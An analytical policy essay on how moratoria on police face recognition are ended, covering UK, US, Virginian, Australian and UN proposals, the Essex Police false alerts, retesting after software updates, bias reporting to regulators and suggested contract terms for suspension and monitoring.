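A ban has no planned end. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. A conditional pause lasts until somebody shows that the technology, or the law around it, has reached a stated standard. These names are often mixed up. In February 2026 Democrats in the US Congress introduced the *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, which would forbid immigration officers to acquire or use face recognition and make them delete the data they hold within 30 days. The bill sets no condition for lifting the prohibition, so the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal rightly called it a ban in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden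 Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), but Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) called it a moratorium. In 2023 the Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley did the opposite in *Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (2023), announcing a bill with "Moratorium" in its title as a ban.

The conditions for ending a pause can be standards for the software, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between demographic groups. They can also include a new law, a regulator, or proof that the technology helps police catch more serious offenders. A laboratory can measure error rates during a pause, but proof of benefit usually requires live use, which the pause forbids.

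### Who would have lifted each pause

*The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator*, a July 2019 report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, examined the face recognition trials in London and South Wales and called for a halt. Two American bills would have stopped federal use. Senators Jeff Merkley and Cory Booker introduced the *Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act* in 2020, and Senator Edward Markey and colleagues introduced the *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023*, following earlier versions in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended a pause on use in public spaces, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) recommended one for high-risk decisions.

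| Text | What would end the pause | Who would judge | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Commons committee, 2019 | For trials, a law, trial rules and a system of oversight. For deployment, an end to concerns about effectiveness and bias | Parliament for the law, nobody named for the rest | No national pause |
| US Ethical Use Act, 2020 | A law implementing a commission's guidelines | The commission, then Congress | Congress did not pass it |
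| US Moratorium Act, 2020, 2021 and 2023 | A law that permits specific uses and sets standards, including minimum accuracy | Congress | No version became law |
| UN commissioner, 2021 | Proof of compliance with privacy standards and of no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects | Nobody named | A recommendation that does not bind governments |
| Australian commission, 2021 | A law on biometric technology that expressly protects human rights | Federal, state and territory parliaments | No government response |

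The Moratorium Act has the most detailed conditions. Congress would have to pass a law naming the permitted users and purposes, and setting rules for data, audits, civil rights and compliance. That law would also need "standards for minimum accuracy rates, and accuracy rates by gender, skin color, and age". The bill sets no minimum figure and doesn't specify which type of error counts, so Congress could satisfy it with a true positive rate alone, as Virginia did. It also doesn't require similar rates across groups.

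A later Congress could repeal these conditions as easily as meet them, but they would still have some force, because an agency couldn't treat a vague budget line as permission. The bill let NIST continue testing commercial systems but made no such exception for other agencies. So the Department of Homeland Security would probably have had to stop its camera trials with volunteers, which produce evidence that NIST's benchmark doesn't.

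None of the versions advanced far in Congress. The 2020 bill never left committee, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021). The 2021 Senate version died after referral to the Judiciary Committee, according to the record of the *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021*. All 15 sponsors of the 2023 House version were Democrats.

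Merkley and Booker's bill had a better procedure. A 13-member commission, with at least seven members representing the communities most harmed by face recognition, would report within 18 months. Congress would then have 90 days to draft a bill, followed by votes on a short timetable. The commission's guidelines had to prevent both inaccurate and biased results and "a constant state of surveillance", without limiting searches for missing children. Officials with a warrant could have kept using the technology. Its weakness is that Congress could reject the resulting bill, and the pause would then continue with no further deadline.

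The UN commissioner put the burden of proof on the authorities that want to use the technology. This is an advantage because a test too small to find a difference between groups would not prove that there was none. But the recommendation does not define "significant" or specify who judges the evidence, so a police force could decide for itself that it had met the standard. Good error rates alone would not end the moratorium, because the recommendation also incorporates conditions from a 2020 UN report on protests. UNOG Newsroom's *OHCHR report press conference 25 June 2020* (2020) lists transparency, human rights checks before and during use, and independent oversight among these conditions.

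The pause proposed by the Australian Human Rights Commission would have lasted until a law was in force, however accurate the algorithm. Even a mediocre algorithm could then have returned if the law allowed it. The pause would have covered policing, social security and banking, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*. If Australia had adopted it in 2021, it would probably still be in force. The commission's report "never received a government response", Brookes writes in *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk*. In *Technology* (2026), the commission was still asking for its recommendations to become policy, while the government had moved away from mandatory rules for AI. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* adds that privacy reforms promised in 2023, including protections on face recognition, had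 not taken effect.

The British committee set separate conditions for trials and deployment. Trials could resume once there was a law, guidance on how to run them and a system of oversight and evaluation, according to BBC's *MPs call for halt to police's use of live facial recognition*. ITPro's *MPs call for halt of live facial recognition trails* reports that the committee also repeated its 2018 view that police should not deploy the technology until concerns about effectiveness and bias "have been fully resolved". This order is sensible because properly run trials would supply the evidence for deployment. But no system is free of errors, so critics and police could argue indefinitely about whether the concerns were "fully resolved".

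Silicon UK's *MPs Call For Facial Recognition Halt* reports that Sajid Javid, then Home Secretary, had backed police use of the technology a week earlier. Yet the Biometrics Commissioner told the committee that most of the police service would like a proper legal framework, since each new trial would otherwise face a legal challenge. Inside Privacy's *UK's Information Commissioner Issues Opinion on Use of Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that in October 2019 the Information Commissioner asked for a binding code of practice and urged police to slow down. The government took 20 months to reply to the committee, which its later chair, Greg Clark, called "unconscionably long" in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics Commissioner and Forensic Science Regulator Debate* (2022). Police use spread in the meantime, and in November 2026 ministers were still only promising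 a law.

### Virginia's near-ban

From July 2021, Virginia's local and campus police could not use face recognition without the legislature's prior approval. Even with approval, they needed "exclusive control" of the system, which ruled out Clearview AI's service, according to *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

Eight months later the legislature voted to lift the restriction and allow facial recognition, subject to the NIST test. According to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), several lawmakers said they had always seen the ban as temporary, to give them time to evaluate the technology. But the 2021 law didn't specify what that evaluation had to find. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator behind the new bill, argued that the technology would help police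 solve and prosecute crimes more efficiently. Delegate Glenn Davis, a Republican, said officers already searched through photographs by hand.

Opponents came from both parties too. Democratic delegate Marcia Price cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to grainy footage of a shoplifter. Republican senator Ryan McDougle worried that police could use the technology for "a tremendous amount of bad things". The test condition addressed Price's concern only partly at best, because a minimum true positive rate doesn't limit false matches. The rule that police needed other evidence for a warrant was more relevant to the Williams case. The test didn't address McDougle's concern, because police could still abuse software that passed it.

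Clearview had an unusually strong interest in the change, because the 2021 law shut out its product and the 2022 law let one of its algorithms onto the approved list. The Virginia Mercury reported that the company had six lobbyists, whom Biometric Update also mentions. It is unclear how much difference they made, because police wanted the technology anyway and the bill had support in both parties.

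A test condition is an attractive compromise because supporters get to use the technology and doubters get a required score. In Virginia, supporters gave up little by accepting this condition, because NIST was already running the test and vendors with high scores could qualify without changing their products. Lawmakers who want a condition to improve the technology should check how many products would pass on the first day. If all the leading products would pass, the condition mainly permits their use.

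### Amazon, Microsoft and IBM

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American companies restricted their sales of face recognition within a few days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and set no condition for offering it again. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its service (SC Magazine, *Dem bill would ban federal law enforcement from using facial recognition technology*, 2020) and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

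Congress has passed no such law, so Microsoft's condition remains unmet. In May 2021, Amazon extended its fixed-term pause until further notice. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the companies follow these policies, because no regulator checks compliance and the companies can change them at any time. Police also remained free to buy from other vendors, including Clearview and NEC.

None of the three companies made accuracy its condition, although *Gender Shades* and its sequel had between them reported unequal error rates for all three. The companies could have failed a public test with a pass mark, whereas waiting for Congress committed them to very little. But Microsoft's position also reflects the fact that a vendor can't decide alone what police should be allowed to do with an accurate product.

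### Whether accuracy is the right question

Few people dispute that police shouldn't rely on software that often picks out innocent people, or that does so far more often in one demographic group. The case for accuracy conditions starts from this premise. The ACLU (2021) cited studies and real cases in support of the Moratorium Act, as evidence that the dangers were "not hypothetical".

The next premise is that a measurable condition makes vendors improve. The evidence for this is fairly good. The companies named in *Gender Shades* narrowed their accuracy gaps within months, though they mainly fixed what the auditors had tested. A pause should add to the pressure, because a vendor that fails loses the whole market instead of just getting bad publicity.

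A system that passes an accuracy test may still be unlawful for police to use, because the law can require more than accuracy.

Critics of surveillance object to the harm that correct matches do, so better software would not answer their objections. Merkley told Motherboard, in *This Senate Bill Would Ban Federal Use of Facial Recognition*, that face recognition was already good enough to tempt the government into tracking Americans. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC objected in *Bill to Ban Face Surveillance Introduced in Congress* (2020) that face surveillance violates privacy, treats everyone as suspicious and threatens free speech. The libertarian magazine Reason compared it to turning faces into identity cards on permanent display to the police.

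Their second premise is that a more accurate system watches people more effectively. Suppose a woman on a watchlist passes five cameras on her way to a political meeting, and each has an independent chance of recognising her. At the TPIR of 50.7% that the Cambridge researchers measured for Corsight's software, police would get her complete route about 3% of the time, compared with 56% at NPL's figure of 89%. An exit condition that rewards a high TPIR therefore favours systems that are better at tracking people.

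The critics conclude that audits test the wrong thing. They are largely right about cameras in public places, but their argument is weaker for passport gates, where travellers know about the check and expect it. Better accuracy there mostly means that fewer genuine travellers are turned away. Even on the street, the accuracy that an audit measures matters a great deal to anyone whom police might stop by mistake.

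The usual reply is that lawmakers can regulate use as well as accuracy. According to AGORA's *Facial Recognition Act* (2023), the 2023 version of the bill required court orders and tests for accuracy and bias, and forbade arrests based on a match alone. The 2025 version, *H.R. 4695* (2025), also has sections on logging searches and notifying people. If police need a court order to follow the woman to her meeting, they still need one after the algorithm improves.

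Critics can object that rules on use are easy to relax once the cameras are in place, because police can use the same equipment for a new purpose the next day. This is a serious worry, but bans can be relaxed too. Virginia's had lasted only eight months when the legislature voted to relax it. The digital rights group CDT takes a middle position in *Recognizing the Threats* (2021). It wants a moratorium on use by police and immigration enforcement, where it considers the threats most severe, to give Congress time to write rules.

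Both arguments leave out the harm that a pause also does to crime victims. The Metropolitan Police told the Commons committee that its trials had led directly to eight arrests, many relating to serious violence. The number is small, and police might have found some of those people anyway, but the arrests are a reason to require an answer within a reasonable time.

### Calls for a pause in 2025 and 2026

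When the Home Office published the findings of bias in police database searches, Charlie Whelton of Liberty said that the government "must halt the rapid rollout" until safeguards were in place. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the government responded that it had already bought new software, which it would test early in 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use face recognition. The government also opened a ten-week consultation on wider police powers, including searches of passport and driving licence photographs, and announced 40 more camera vans the following month.

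The government treated the findings as a fault in one product and replaced that product, which was a reasonable response to the bias itself. Liberty's call relied on findings about searches of stored photographs, but the cameras being rolled out use other algorithms. Liberty's stronger point was that both kinds of search lacked legal safeguards. David Davis, a Conservative MP, similarly objected that Parliament should debate the plans in full before they went ahead.

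Essex Police paused their cameras while waiting for NPL's results. The force had chosen the tester and would also decide whether the results were good enough. This arrangement works only as long as the public trusts the force.

In the United States, the February 2026 bill on immigration officers has no accuracy clause, although Markey had included one in the Moratorium Act. Biometric Update reports that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, uses an app based on NEC technology to identify suspected immigration offenders and, increasingly, protesters. An NEC algorithm had done well in NPL's tests of demographic differences, but another good result would do little to reassure people who object to agents identifying protesters at all. The bill had little chance of passing because its sponsors were Democrats and Republicans controlled Congress.

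### Writing an exit condition that can be judged

Most of the conditions in these texts are too vague to tell whether a system has met them. The table gives more specific versions of some of them for live police cameras. The numbers are suggestions. Where the table limits an error rate, the whole 95% confidence interval for that rate should fall within the limit.

| Original wording | A version somebody could judge |
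|---|---|
| "absence of significant accuracy issues" (UN) | In a field test at five sites, at a single threshold, TPIR is at least 80% and FPIR is at most 1 in 10,000. |
| Concerns about "potential bias" are "fully resolved" (UK) | With a test watchlist ten times as long as police may use, no listed group's FPIR exceeds 1%. The TPIRs of any two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points. |
| "a legislative framework" (UK) | An act is in force that lists the permitted purposes, limits the length of watchlists and states who must approve each deployment. |
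| "an oversight and evaluation system" (UK) | A regulator independent of the police can stop a deployment and has hired the inspectors to check them. |
| Concerns about "effectiveness" are "fully resolved" (UK) | On randomly chosen days with cameras, police arrest at least five more people wanted for serious offences per 100 hours than the same number of officers do on days without them. |

A moratorium is in effect a ban if nobody can afford the test that would end it. Testing with a watchlist ten times as long as the one in use reduces the number of test subjects needed, because the false positive identification rate (FPIR) rises roughly in proportion to watchlist length. An FPIR of 1% in the test therefore implies about 0.1% in use. By the rule of three, showing that a group's rate is below 1% takes at least 300 of its members, while showing directly that it is below 0.1% would take at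 least 3,000.

The law must also allow people to collect the evidence during the pause. To support an FPIR of 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 passers-by without a false alert, which takes roughly eight hours of filming at a place as busy as Piccadilly Circus. An exemption could permit this if signs warn the public, nobody acts on the alerts, and the tester deletes the faces of everyone who hasn't volunteered. The trial of benefits requires officers to act on alerts, so it should start only after the system has passed the accuracy tests and the act and the regulator are in place.

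Neither the police nor the vendor should judge the results. The regulator can decide whether the measurements meet the limits, but Parliament should decide which uses are acceptable, since no measurement can settle that. The regulator should have 90 days to publish a decision with reasons, and the pause should continue until it does. Delay would then benefit anyone who prefers the pause, so the police or the vendor should be able to ask a court to order a decision, but the court should not dictate the outcome. The decision should name the software version, the permitted purpose and the maximum watchlist size, so that approval to search for people wanted for violent crimes doesn't also let police scan a protest.

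## Retesting, monitoring and suspension after purchase

An approval that names a software version and a maximum watchlist size stops applying when either changes. Some changes are deliberate, such as lowering the threshold, but others happen without a decision. The Virginia State Police's search software ran an algorithm called RankOne-014 in 2022 and RankOne-015 by March 2024, when the force stopped using it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) notes that the algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance. An official who had checked the older version's NIST score could easily have kept relying on that score after the update.

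### Changes that should trigger a retest

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Accuracy usually improves on average, but gaps between groups can widen and a given score may mean something different. | Run both versions on the same withheld pictures, then set the threshold again. |
| New camera, lens or site | Faces may be smaller, darker or at a different angle. | Have recruits walk past on several days. |
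| Watchlist longer than the tested one | Each extra record is another chance of a false match. | Repeat the search test at the new length. |
| New threshold | Both error rates change, and not equally for every group. | None, if the laboratory has already reported both rates for each group at that setting. |
| Different people | Rates measured on adults may not hold for children. | Add volunteers from the new group. |

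Jennings cites a 2019 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that face recognition is much less accurate for children under 13 and that a missed match is more likely when a childhood photograph is more than five years old.

Repeating the whole purchase test after every update would be too expensive and would give vendors a reason to hold back improvements. Replaying stored video is much cheaper. A laboratory that keeps its footage, as NPL did, can check an update quickly, provided it adds new footage before vendors tune their products to the existing set.

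### Old software in the Police National Database

A buyer can also go wrong by not updating its software. Cognitec released version 5.5 of its search software in 2020, and the Home Office upgraded face search on the Police National Database in 2021. NPL tested version 5.5 in 2025 because police were still using it, although Cognitec was by then on version 5.9. Between the two versions, Cognitec had completely replaced the part that finds faces in a picture, according to Biometric Update. In NIST's tests, West African women aged 65 and over were the group with the most errors. Their false match rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5% with one from 2024.

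Those NIST algorithms are not the versions in the police product, so the figures don't show how much bias an upgrade would have removed. But the figures were public and gave the Home Office a good reason to try a newer version. Police in New South Wales waited even longer. They licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and replaced it in 2025 with their own adaptation of open-source software.

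Upgrading a national database takes a lot of work, because a new algorithm usually needs new templates for every stored photograph. A buyer that is about to replace the product may reasonably skip an upgrade. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators insist on time limits in contracts. A limit on the age of the latest independent test would be better than a limit on the age of the software, since an old version that still passes does no harm.

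### Fourteen months before the regulator knew

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. In a statement on 5 December 2025, the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only "last week", despite "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies. At 25,000 searches a month, police ran about 350,000 in between.

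The chiefs took the early finding seriously enough to raise the national threshold, before they reversed that decision. A result that justifies changing a national setting is solid enough to send to the regulator. The police could have marked it as provisional if they thought it needed confirmation, since NPL did not report in full until October 2025.

### The Idemia replacement

NPL also tested the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office has chosen for a new national search service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that TPIR was 100% and FPIR was 0% for all groups at every threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale. The width of that range is encouraging because police can choose a threshold well inside it instead of depending on one exact setting.

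A test with no false positives does not rule out errors in a much larger database. In the Cognitec test, NPL ran about 3,900 searches for people who were not among 180,000 stored photographs. If the Idemia test was the same size and the searches were independent, its zero false positives show only that the false positive identification rate is probably below 0.08%. Scaled by the usual formula to the 19 million photographs in the Police National Database, a rate of 0.08% becomes about 8%. The true rate may be far lower, but the Home Office should measure it on the full database before the launch.

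Forces are still waiting for the new algorithm. The Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, that forces could roll it out "from next year", more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. It also called the algorithm "without bias", although it claims this only for some settings in its own summary of the test. The Home Office plans to monitor the service in use, and the police can consider national changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". Unless the new law prevents it, police chiefs could therefore change the threshold again without asking anyone outside policing.

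### Three false alerts in Essex

Essex Police had one false alert in their first year of live face recognition and then three in nine days.

| Date in 2025 | Watchlist picture | Similarity score | The force's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | A file of 1.9 KB | Not published | The system should have rejected such a poor picture. |
| 23 August | A file of 9 KB, "of reasonable quality" | 55.19 | The score was just over the threshold of 55, and the two people looked alike. |
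| 26 August | A file of 216 KB, showing a high-risk missing child from the side | 75.46 | The child and the person stopped looked very similar. |

The first of these should have been impossible, because Corsight had reconfigured the software to refuse thumbnail pictures after one caused the false alert of October 2024. Jennings wrote that this "will prevent a repeat", but he does not explain how a 1.9 KB file got through ten months later. Perhaps nobody had tested the block properly, or a later update had removed it.

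If four false alerts occurred at random over a year, three of them would fall this close together only about once in 200 times. More frequent deployments in August would make such a cluster more likely, but the force was right to stop and look for a cause.

It then set the software to ignore live faces less than 60 pixels across, up from 50, and to reject watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. The watchlist limit should keep out pictures like the one of 18 August. It probably wouldn't have stopped the alert of 26 August, because a large picture of a face in profile can pass a size check. No match threshold that NPL found equitable (55, 60 or 65) would have stopped that alert either. The force nevertheless blames poor-quality images for all four false alerts on its website, which is hard to reconcile with Jennings's account of the last two.

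With the same camera and lens, the new minimum for live faces means a person has to come about 17% closer before the software processes their face, for example to 10 metres instead of 12. Some people will turn off or be hidden behind others before they get that close. The Cambridge researchers measured TPIR in February 2025, before this change, so their figure no longer describes the system exactly.

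### More than one reason for the pause

Jennings writes that the force paused deployments on 26 August to analyse the false alerts, but later in the same document he lists the pause among the actions that followed the Cambridge report. The force's May 2026 account mentions only the Cambridge report. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which draws on a company announcement, attributes the pause to an audit by the ICO. The audit can't have prompted the pause, because the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says Essex had already paused before it, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

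The first two reasons are compatible, since the force may have stopped because of the false alerts and not resumed because of the Cambridge findings. But the reason matters for deciding when to resume. Better watchlist pictures could fix the false alerts, while a difference in how often the cameras recognise Black and White people needs a change to the algorithm or the threshold. The public could not judge either, because the pause became known only when the ICO published its audit in March 2026, nearly seven months after the pause began.

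### Was the updated software retested?

The supplier says it has reduced the disparity in TPIR, but Jennings gives no figures. A spokesperson told Wilding and Booth that after working with the supplier on an update, the force "sought further academic assessment", which could mean a retest. However, the assessments the force describes are NPL's test and the police chief scientific adviser's advice on interpreting existing results. The force does not say whether NPL tested the updated version. Jennings dates NPL's testing to May 2025, three months before the pause.

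There is therefore no published evidence that anyone independent has tested the update. If NPL tested the older version, its finding that a threshold of 55 is equitable may not apply to the update. Essex Police could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the version numbers.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. According to the company announcement, the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 143 interventions, 57 arrests and no false matches. This good record doesn't prove that the changes worked. The old rate of four false alerts in 2.59 million faces would produce an average of about 0.5 false alerts in 353,000 faces, with a 58% chance of none.

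The cameras also raised an alert for about one face in 2,000, up from one in 7,300 before the pause. The published totals are consistent with any of three explanations. The updated software may be recognising more wanted people, the vans may have gone to places where more of them walk past, or the count of faces may have shrunk because the software now ignores the smallest ones.

### What police records miss

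Police find out about most false alerts because an officer compares the pictures or speaks to the person, but the records need more than a count of false alerts. For one deployment, the Essex Police website lists no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention", which the force doesn't explain. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, which is as bad for that person as being stopped after a false one.

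Wanted people whom the software misses mostly leave no record, but Essex Police once checked for them. After the false alert of October 2024, staff replayed that day's video at a threshold of 40. The software flagged nine people, including the five it had flagged live. The other four seemed to be on the watchlist, although staff could not be certain. One of the five live alerts was false, so the software had apparently found four wanted people and missed at least four others. The TPIR was therefore 50% at best, close to what the Cambridge researchers later measured. Eight people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the force had this warning four months before the Cambridge trial, and Jennings still concluded that there were "no issues with the software".

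The force keeps its video for up to 31 days, so it could repeat this check regularly. But that would scan thousands of innocent people a second time, at a setting that produces more false alerts. Planting recruits in the crowd a few times a year would give a better measurement with less intrusion.

Comparing recognition rates between groups is harder still. Essex Police now plan to review alerts and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter. Suppose a tenth of the wanted people who walk past are Black, and the cameras recognise 60% of them but 50% of everyone else, roughly the gap the Cambridge researchers found. Black people would then make up 11.8% of correct alerts instead of 10%. Among 173 alerts, that means 20 Black people instead of 17, but chance alone can move the number by about 8 in either direction. Detecting the gap reliably would require about 2,400 alerts, which would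 take at least four years at the pace since April.

The force would also need to know the 10% figure. Essex Police doesn't routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists because, it says, crime data and intelligence determine who is on them. That is a good reason not to select people by ethnicity, but the force could still count how many people of each ethnicity were selected. Biometric Update reports that the ICO recommends all forces test for bias arising from the make-up of their watchlists. Without demographic data on the watchlists, the force's statement that its outcome data show no disparity is weak reassurance.

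Small numbers can also make a system look biased when it may not be. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge trial were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If everyone had been equally at risk, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. For at least three, the figure is 17%, so the apparent evidence of bias depends on a single person. The result still justifies a larger test, and Essex Police should have mentioned it when they wrote that neither study had found disproportionate false identification.

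### Virginia's empty returns

Virginia tried to collect such records by law. Police who used face recognition had to publish 12 kinds of information every year, including the number of searches, the leads and closed cases that resulted, the demographics of the people searched for, and the algorithm. The Department of Criminal Justice Services was to analyse the data and recommend improvements by November 2025.

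No department reported any use in 2023 or 2024, so the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services had nothing to analyse and made no recommendations. Instead, it surveyed 199 local and campus departments and received 154 usable answers. Three departments had used the technology but not reported it. Two had withheld their data to protect continuing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report.

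Most of the departments that reported nothing had no searches to report. Departments mainly said that they lacked money or had never considered face recognition, and only eight blamed the state's policy or reporting rules. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists zero queries, and no replacement for the system the agency gave up in 2024. The reporting duty expired in July 2026 without producing any data on accuracy.

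Even full compliance would have left a gap, because the 12 items did not include leads that turned out to be wrong. A better rule would require every department to file a return, even if it has nothing to report, and to count searches that another agency ran for it. A department could withhold the details of a live investigation, but it should still report the total number of searches.

The law's approach to disclosure is worth copying. The Virginia State Police (2025) named their vendor, software version and algorithm and linked to the algorithm's NIST results. Essex Police have published less about their updated software.

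### Terms for the contract

The numbers below are suggestions for live police cameras.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Updates | The supplier gives 60 days' notice of a new version and lists what has changed. It may install urgent security fixes at once if they leave the algorithm and its settings alone. |
| Retests | An independent laboratory retests the system after any change listed in the contract, and at least every two years. The supplier pays for retests that its own changes make necessary. |
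| Logs | For each alert, the operator records the software version, threshold, score, age and face size of the watchlist picture, reviewer's decision, any stop and its outcome. It records the person's demographic group where known, and counts the groups on each watchlist. |
| Missed people | Recruits on a test watchlist walk past the cameras at least twice a year, once in winter. |
| Publication | The operator publishes the totals for each deployment within 30 days, and any suspension, with the reasons, within five working days. |
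| Disclosure | The operator sends any test result that suggests bias to the data protection regulator within ten working days, even if it is provisional. |
| Suspension | Use stops when false alerts pass a set number or when a retest fails. The supplier can't claim lost fees if its product is at fault. Use resumes after an independent test of the corrected version. |

The number of false alerts that triggers a suspension needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose the contract allows one false alert per 100,000 faces and a force scans 300,000 faces a quarter. A system exactly at the limit would average three false alerts a quarter. If eight trigger a suspension, that system would be suspended by chance in only about 1% of quarters, while a system with five times the allowed rate would be suspended in 98%. A system with twice the allowed rate would stay in use in about 75% of quarters, so the trigger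 can't replace regular retests. It also wouldn't have stopped the Essex cameras in August 2025, so a senior officer should be able to suspend use over a suspicious cluster as well.

Essex Police made about 120 arrests with the cameras in their first year, so a seven-month suspension may have prevented or delayed around 70. A force that expects to lose arrests will be reluctant to suspend its cameras, so it shouldn't be the only body with the power to do so. The ICO audited Essex with the force's consent. Its August 2026 report on five forces listed checks on accuracy and bias among the areas that needed urgent attention, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026).

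The government's planned watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the promise of compliance powers but asked how national standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough resources. Going to court is a slow way to deal with a faulty update, so the watchdog should be able to order a short suspension itself, say for 28 days, with a right of appeal for the force. Until Parliament creates that power, the Home Office could write a similar one into the contracts for the camera vans it is buying.
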